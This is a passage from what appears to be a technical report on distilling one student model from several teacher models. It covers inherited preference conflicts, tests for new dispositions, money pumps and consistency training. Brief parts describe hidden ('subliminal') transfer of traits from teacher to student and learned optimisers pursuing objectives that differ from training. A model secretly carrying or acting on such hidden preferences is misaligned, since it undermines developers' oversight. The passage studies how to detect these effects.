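| Average gap between the student's gains for the two colours | 3.05 nats | 5.38 nats |
| Pairs where one colour rose above the control and the other fell below | 22% | 58% |

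When the two preferences conflicted, the student more often favoured one and disfavoured the other. This is a mild hint that distillation can settle a conflict, but it comes from one teacher with both preferences, not from two teachers whose outputs a rule combines. A group might also strengthen the vermilion result. Students of crimson teachers, like those of vermilion teachers, increased their preference for red more than their preference for the teacher's colour. A student of a crimson teacher and a vermilion teacher might therefore prefer red, although neither teacher was given that preference. Only testing the teachers could show whether they had it anyway.

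### Testing the members, the group and the student on the same questions

To call a disposition new, an evaluator has to show that the student has it and that the members and the pooled group do not. All of them should answer the same held-out questions, in the same formats and at the same temperature. The starting model and control students, such as those each distilled from a single member, should answer them too. Comparing the answers then helps identify where the disposition came from.

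| Who shows the disposition | Likely source | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A member and the student | The member passed it on | Train again without that member |
| The pooled group and the student, but no member | The pooling rule | Change the rule and ask the group again |
| The starting model and the student, but no member | The student kept or recovered an old preference | Train from a different starting model |
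| The student and a control student of one member, but not that member | Training on that member changed the trait | Train the control again from a different starting model |
| Only the student, in some training runs | The questions left the choice open | Add questions that separate the possible rules |
| Only the student, in every run | A false rule that fits the questions, or transfer through unrelated data | Try both of the last two tests |

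Hidden transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a starting model, so training the student from a different one helps to identify it. A disposition that still appears is more likely to come from what the training answers have in common, but one such test is not conclusive because weak transfer also occurs between unrelated models.

Questions on which all the members agree are especially useful. If every member prefers x to y, the linear and log pools do too, so pooling can't explain why a student trained on either pool would choose y. When members disagree, a pool may rank a compromise first, so a student that chooses something no member ranked first may just be following the pool. Mazeika and colleagues found that large models share many of their preferences, so unanimous questions are easy to find. The questions should include some options that were left out of the training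 set, because a false rule learned by the student shows up only where its answers differ from the members' preferences.

The evaluator should also ask about a disposition in more than one way. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model itself, when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. A test with only one-word answers would have missed the preference in those students. It also helps to measure the probabilities of answers as well as sampling them, because a small sample can miss an answer that has become more likely but is still rare.

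The rarer a disposition is, the more answers are needed to check whether a member had it. Suppose the student shows it in 10 of 200 answers, or 5 per cent, and a member shows it in none of 40. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the member's true rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, so the disposition may not be new. If the member shows it in none of 200 answers, that limit falls to 1.5 per cent. Testing the members as heavily as the student takes a lot of compute, but otherwise any rare trait will tend to look as if distillation had created it. Even a thorough test of a member's preferences does not predict how much of them the student will inherit. Tang and colleagues found that a teacher trained on first-person documents had a stronger preference than one trained on third-person documents, but passed less of it to the student.

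An evaluator often doesn't know which disposition to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) makes this point about hidden traits and proposes a method for finding them without specifying them in advance. A simpler approach is to compare the student with the group on a large, varied set of questions and flag the biggest differences. A thousand questions tested at the 1 per cent level would produce about ten false alarms even if nothing had changed, so the evaluator needs to collect new answers to the flagged questions before interpreting the differences. Retesting those ten at the same level would leave at least one false alarm about one time in ten.

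In a merger that routes each prompt to one teacher, the group may have no answer to some of these questions, because no rule assigns a teacher to prompts outside the training domains. The evaluator can then compare the student only with the individual members. If a member makes the same choice as the student, the student may be following that member outside the member's domain. If no member does, the choice is new, but it isn't a copying error because there was no pooled target to copy.

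## Whether to train the student further, and whether that would unify its preferences

A developer who finds that the student has copied its group's conflict can leave the student as it is, train it on rewards, or train it directly to be consistent. The distillation loss doesn't discourage the conflict, because it doesn't penalize a student for faithfully copying a contradiction. Training on rewards can discourage it, since a student that contradicts itself over several decisions may earn less reward.

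### What a reward for money does to a preference cycle

In the running example, suppose a trader tries the money pump on a student that holds project A and ten units of money. The trader offers three times to swap the student's current project for the one the majority prefers to it, charging one unit per swap. A student that has copied the majority vote accepts all three offers and ends with project A and seven units. Its imitation loss is zero, because the group would have made the same swaps.

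Now the developer adds a reward equal to the money left at the end, and trains the student to maximise

average reward − β · D(student ‖ group)

where β sets how closely the student must stay to its group. The offers follow the same pattern whichever project the student holds, so its best odds of accepting are the same each time:

odds that the student accepts = odds that the group accepts × e^(−1/β)

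The linear pool of three firm members accepts with probability 2/3, which is odds of 2 to 1.

| Student | Chance of accepting each swap | Average loss (units) | Chance of paying for all three swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the majority vote | 1 | 3 | 100% |
| Copy of the linear pool | 0.67 | 2 | 30% |
| Copy of the linear pool, with the reward, β = 1 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 8% |
| Copy of the linear pool, with the reward, β = 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.11 | Under 0.01% |

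The same training method fails when the target is the group's majority vote. The majority vote never refuses, so any refusal by the student makes its divergence from the target infinite, and no fee is large enough to change the student's behavior. The developer would have to soften the target so that refusal has nonzero probability, or drop the divergence term.

Even where this reward works, it does not give the student a ranking. It depends only on money, so the best policy is to refuse every paid swap and keep the starting project. The same student may still pick C over A two times in three when the choice is free. Its cycle rate would then be as high as before, but a money pump would no longer reveal the cycle.

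The reward can teach a ranking only if it assigns values to the projects. If it values A at six units, B at three and C at zero, the student learns to refuse to trade A for C and to pay to trade C for B. The ranking A, B, C comes from the reward and happens to be model 1's. The developer could have got the same ranking with less work by giving model 1 all the weight before distillation.

### Conflicts that survive ordinary training

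Developers already train most language models on rewards, so existing models give some idea of how much unity that training produces. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), researchers tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain models' inconsistent choices. Suppose that a model gives each option a score, adds independent noise of the same kind to every score, and picks the higher total. Its choices must then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. If p_ij is the probability of choosing i over j, and p_ij and p_jk are both at least 1/2, then

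p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk)

The researchers measured how far each model fell short of this condition and estimated how large a shortfall noise alone could produce. Every model violated the condition significantly on every dataset, and a single ranking with independent noise could not explain any of these violations. The models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, tested on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

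The condition detects conflicts that a search for majority cycles misses. In the group from the Borda example, three members rank the projects A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Their linear pool picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 60 per cent of the time. There is no majority cycle, because the ranking A, B, C matches the pool's more common choice on every pair. But the condition requires the pool to pick A over C every time, so the pool falls short by 40 percentage points.

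This result is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that one utility function predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Average accuracy ranged from 92.1 per cent on political policies to 98.6 per cent on religion. Across the seven models and four topics, only one of the 28 fits predicted every held-out choice, so the choices the other 27 missed could contain a conflict. The Thurstonian model could also fit the five-member group almost perfectly by giving A a very large variance, so an evaluator should run the stricter test on a student before and after any further training.

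### A committee that refuses every swap

AI safety researchers have long argued about whether immunity to money pumps implies a single set of preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth describes a pizza buyer that is a committee of two. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee changes its order only if both members agree, so it will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom pizza or the reverse. Nobody can pump money out of it, yet it has no preference between the two pizzas in the usual sense.

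Wentworth argues that this is the general case. For a finite set of options, a committee that requires unanimity can represent any preferences without cycles. The size of the smallest such committee is the order dimension of the preferences, and a dimension of one gives an ordinary ranking. If the three models in the running example formed such a committee, model 1 would veto C for A, model 3 would veto B for C, and model 2 would veto A for B. A student trained on the committee's decisions would pass every money-pump test but keep the whole conflict.

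Wentworth also uses committees to model choices that depend on the past. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, and the reverse after arriving from Philadelphia. The route acts as a hidden state that changes later choices. A student that infers from its own earlier answers which member it is imitating has the same kind of hidden state.

Adding a fourth option, A+, shows the harm a veto can do. A+ is project A with a slightly larger budget. Every member prefers A+ to A and ranks A+ against the other options as it ranked A. The committee has no preference between A+ and B, or between B and A. If it treats a missing preference as permission to take either option, it might give up A+ for B and later give up B for A, which every member likes less than A+.

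Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that an agent can avoid this kind of pump by never choosing an option it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, for example, it refuses A. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers. But the policy requires memory, and a student that meets each offer in a new conversation cannot know what it turned down.

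Thornley also gives a way to tell indifference from a missing preference, which he calls a preferential gap. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if a dollar is added to it. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if a dollar is added to the egg.

The same test works on a student. If the student has copied the linear pool of three members with firm preferences, it picks A over B with probability 2/3. It picks A+ over B with the same probability, because the larger budget doesn't change any member's choice. A student with one score per option would pick A+ over B more often than it picks A over B. If an evaluator makes an option gradually better or worse and the choice probability stays flat between 0 and 1, this may indicate a conflict among the members.

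### A contract between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a committee with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them in, an argument they credit to Nate Soares. In their example, two people, John and David, order one pizza together.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
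| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto before the offers start, the pair can make both moves, and their joint ranking becomes pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom.

The contract is fair only if the two moves happen about equally often. Suppose the pair starts with a random topping and gets a single offer. If each topping is equally likely to be offered, both people gain. If pepperoni is offered three times as often as each of the others, David loses anchovy too often to benefit. Wentworth and Lorell propose drawing lots at signing, so that David gives up his veto only some of the time.

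| Offers | Agreement | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | Both keep their vetoes | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Equally likely | Both give them up | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Pepperoni three times as common | Both keep their vetoes | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Pepperoni three times as common | Both give them up | 2.53 | 2.13 |
| Pepperoni three times as common | John gives his up, and David does so with probability 1/3 | 2.27 | 2.27 |

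In the last row, the pair gets anchovy exactly as often as under the vetoes. The only change is that pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom pizzas, and both people like pepperoni better. Wentworth and Lorell argue that such a bargain exists whenever a system prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. A system without that pattern already behaves as if it had a utility function, possibly with ties, so only utility maximisers have no such bargains left.

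By this standard, the committee in the running example is already stable. It has no preference between any two of projects A, B and C, so it behaves like an agent that is indifferent among them. Adding A+ creates the pattern.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several difficulties. John and David have to agree about which offers are likely, or there may be no probabilities acceptable to both. They also have to plan ahead when they sign and then trade without planning. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this odd combination could arise if a designer, evolution or gradient descent shaped the preferences beforehand.

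Gradient descent would reach the contract only under some training signals. Distillation works against it because the committee refuses both moves, so a student that accepts them has a higher loss. Reward training on each person's own utility also works against it. If John's part of the network controls his veto and is trained only on his utility, giving up the veto lowers his average utility by 1/9 when the offers are equally likely. The same is true for David. Each gains 2/9 when the other gives up his veto, but neither gradient includes that gain, so both vetoes stay.

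A reward equal to the sum of the two utilities removes both vetoes, since each removal adds 1/9 to the sum. But the sum already ranks pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last. The developer chose that ranking by adding the utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem describes, so no negotiation within the network was needed. When pepperoni is three times as common, the same reward still removes both vetoes completely, because that maximizes the sum, but David ends up worse off than he was with his veto. To get the fair contract, the developer would have to add the condition that neither member is left worse off than with the vetoes.

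*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), the formal reply to Wentworth and Lorell, proves that an agent can keep its preference gaps without ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. The agent compares whole plans. Among those it currently finds acceptable, it chooses any that was not strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. The paper also proves limits on how far the behaviour of an agent that does not know what choices lie ahead can drift towards a complete ranking, and shows that it does not drift at all if no new options appear.

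One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that the rule only moves the drift to the start, since the agent immediately settles on a plan and then acts as though it had a ranking. This seems fair as a description of the agent's behaviour. It acts like a student that picks one member of the group at the start of a conversation and follows it to the end.

The proof removes one reason to expect a student to unify by itself, since gaps in its preferences need not put it at a disadvantage. Thornley would even want to keep some gaps, and has proposed building agents that lack certain preferences so that they willingly shut down when someone presses a button. If a developer built such a gap into a student, training the student to rank all its options could remove the gap.

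### Whether coherence theorems predict a unified student

Thornley went through the theorems usually cited to show that capable agents must become coherent. He found none establishing that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse for it than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention losses. The Dutch book arguments involve sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are arguments rather than theorems, and they have assumptions of their own. In the strongest recent ones, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson assumes completeness when he argues for the other axioms.

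Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, makes a different objection. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a an action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Any agent perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly what it does, even a student that gives up three units in a series of trades to get back to project A. So a theorem that guarantees only that some utility function exists rules out no behaviour unless we also restrict what the function may depend on. This report does that by requiring choices to stay the same across wordings and contexts.

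Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts Shah's construction but thinks he concludes too much from it. An observer can always invent a utility function that fits what an agent did, but the agent's actual preferences may still conflict. She compares two parked cars. In one, a couple is happy to sit and talk. In the other, one partner wants to drive to the mountains and the other wants to drive to the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably move once the couple settles the argument.

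She also gives an everyday example of a money pump. An assistant buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the classes.

Grace expects coherence arguments to affect an agent in three ways. The agent may notice that its incoherence is wasteful and reform itself, its makers may correct it, or it may lose out to more coherent competitors. An ordinary distilled student doesn't control its own training, so it mostly can't reform itself. The other two depend on whether anyone measures the waste. If nobody offers the student a sequence of trades, or anything like one, its cyclic preferences cause no loss. Grace does not know how strong these forces are, and notes that people still violate the independence axiom after hundreds of thousands of years.

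She guesses that an agent made more coherent would end up close to where it started, only less conflicted. Someone who values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones, for example, would settle on about twelve. In the running example, reversing any one of the majority's three answers removes the cycle and gives one member's ranking. If she is right, mild pressure towards coherence would tend to give the student one member's ranking, but the example is too symmetrical to predict which member's.

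### How goals might form inside the student

These arguments take the agent's preferences as given. Two accounts of how training produces goals make different predictions about a student distilled from several models.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues consider whether gradient descent could produce a network that is itself an optimiser, meaning that it searches possible outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective may differ from the one used in training. They expect such optimisers to be more likely when the network must handle many different situations with limited capacity, because one search procedure is shorter than a long list of rules.

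On this account, a student might well end up with one set of preferences. A single objective over outcomes cannot reproduce the majority's cycle, but dropping the cycle adds very little error when it affects one comparison in forty. The student would look coherent, depart slightly from its group, and perhaps pursue a ranking that no member holds. It might still be erratic over long tasks, as the networks that imitated an optimiser were.

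Shard theory, proposed by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in 2022, holds that reinforcement strengthens whatever computations were active when the reward came. They expect training to build up many separate influences on choice, called shards, each active in situations like those that formed it. A student trained on specialists that each handled different tasks would then have something like a memo shard with model 1's ranking and a chat shard with model 2's. Shard theorists also expect the shards of an agent that plans ahead to bargain with each other, so the student's preferences could become somewhat more unified later.

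Further training could help show whether one internal objective or separate shards drive the student's choices. Suppose the developer rewards the student for preferring A to B only in chats, then asks about A and B in memos. The memo answers should change too if one objective drives the choices, but mostly stay the same if separate shards do. No published study has tested this on a student distilled from models with different goals. The evidence that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one mildly supports the shard account, though the models studied were not distilled from a known group.

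Richard Ngo, one of Lee's co-authors, goes further and doubts that a group of agents ought to become one utility maximiser at all. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities gives all the cake to Alice, gives all of it to Bob, or does not care who gets it. They could agree to toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong incentive to back out. Ngo instead proposes "coalitional agency", in which the combined agent keeps some mechanism that protects each party's interests separately. He sees Garrabrant's rejection of the independence axiom as a step in the same direction.

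Ngo's critics answer that a merger that does not maximise some weighted sum of the parties' utilities misses gains that both parties would want. He replies that real parties cannot build whatever merged agent they like. Each keeps some power because it cannot trust the other to go on respecting its interests, and accepts some waste as a result. That reply is persuasive for countries and marriages but weaker for distillation, because the developer builds the student and the members have no power to keep. The developer may still have a reason to want a coalition, for instance when nobody knows how much weight each member deserves. A student that worked this way would fail a test for a single ranking even though it did what its developer intended.

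A related dispute is whether groups of agents act as one agent in the first place. Wentworth originally held that they generally do not, and markets were his main example. Economists have long known that a market need not have a utility function, because its choices depend on how wealth is spread among the traders. Suppose that one trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, and another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice would veto the first and Bob the second. If they accepted both and Alice gave Bob a pepper, each would be one pepper better off. Soares expects sufficiently capable agents to find such arrangements, but Wentworth replied that many real systems don't.

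Whether training unifies a student's preferences depends on how the student is rewarded. If it is rewarded for each trade separately, it has no reason to accept either. If one reward covers both trades and the transfer between them, accepting both can increase its reward. The same student could therefore behave like one agent within a training episode and like a divided group across episodes.

Distillation might also reduce coherence. Redwood Research speculates in *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* that a student of a single coherent agent could end up sampling from several possible agents.

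### Training directly for consistency

Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to related inputs. In the version that Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024, bias-augmented consistency training, the developer takes a clean prompt x₀ and records the model's own response y to it. The model then trains to give that response to the other prompts in a set X, which might add a user's mistaken opinion or some irrelevant framing. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) gives the loss as

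L = − Σ log π(y | x), summed over every x in X except x₀

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x.

Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this method with training the model's internal activations to match across prompts. Both reduced sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, by similar amounts. Training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, but training on activations hardly changed how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers had expected training on activations to be more effective and concluded that they had been wrong.

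By mid-2026, researchers had also used consistency training to reduce persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from its usual character. None of these uses tests whether a model has one ranking of outcomes, and the loss gives developers little reason to expect such a ranking as a side effect.

The method should help with input-dependent incoherence. Suppose a student answers like model 1 in memos and like model 2 in chats. If the developer uses the memo as the clean prompt, the student learns to give model 1's answers in chats too. The developer's choice of clean prompt therefore determines which model's preferences the student expresses in both contexts.

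The loss does not penalise cycles, because it compares wordings of one question and never compares one question with another. A student that follows the majority's cycle in every wording already has the lowest possible loss. If the student has instead copied the linear pool, the result depends on how the developer samples y. With many sampled responses per question, the student learns the 2/3 probabilities in every wording, but with a single sample it learns to always give whichever answer was sampled. In 33 per cent of triads like the running example, the three sampled answers form a cycle, which the student then repeats on every attempt. In another 44 per cent they form one member's ranking, and in the remaining 22 per cent a ranking that no member holds.

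Reinforcing the model's own answers is also risky when those answers are bad. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* cites Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

A developer who wants a ranking could add a penalty that links different questions. Write ℓ(x, y) for the student's log-odds of choosing x over y. For every triad, the penalty would be

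R = ( ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) )²

The sum inside the brackets is zero for any Bradley–Terry agent. For a copy of the linear pool it is 3 log 2, or about 2.08, so the penalty detects a cycle that the imitation loss cannot. If the developer also keeps the imitation loss and makes the penalty very strong, the student ends up with the same preferences as a student with one score per option. With equal weights, it is indifferent between all three projects. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it slightly prefers B to A and A to C, which is again a ranking that no member holds.

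The 500 outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues used form about 20.7 million triads, so training can apply the penalty to only a small part of them. The developer has to hope that what the student learns carries over to the rest, and can test this on held-out triads of outcomes on which the members disagree. The developer should also ask the student the questions on which all the members agree, before and after the extra training. If those answers change, the training has altered preferences that were never in conflict.
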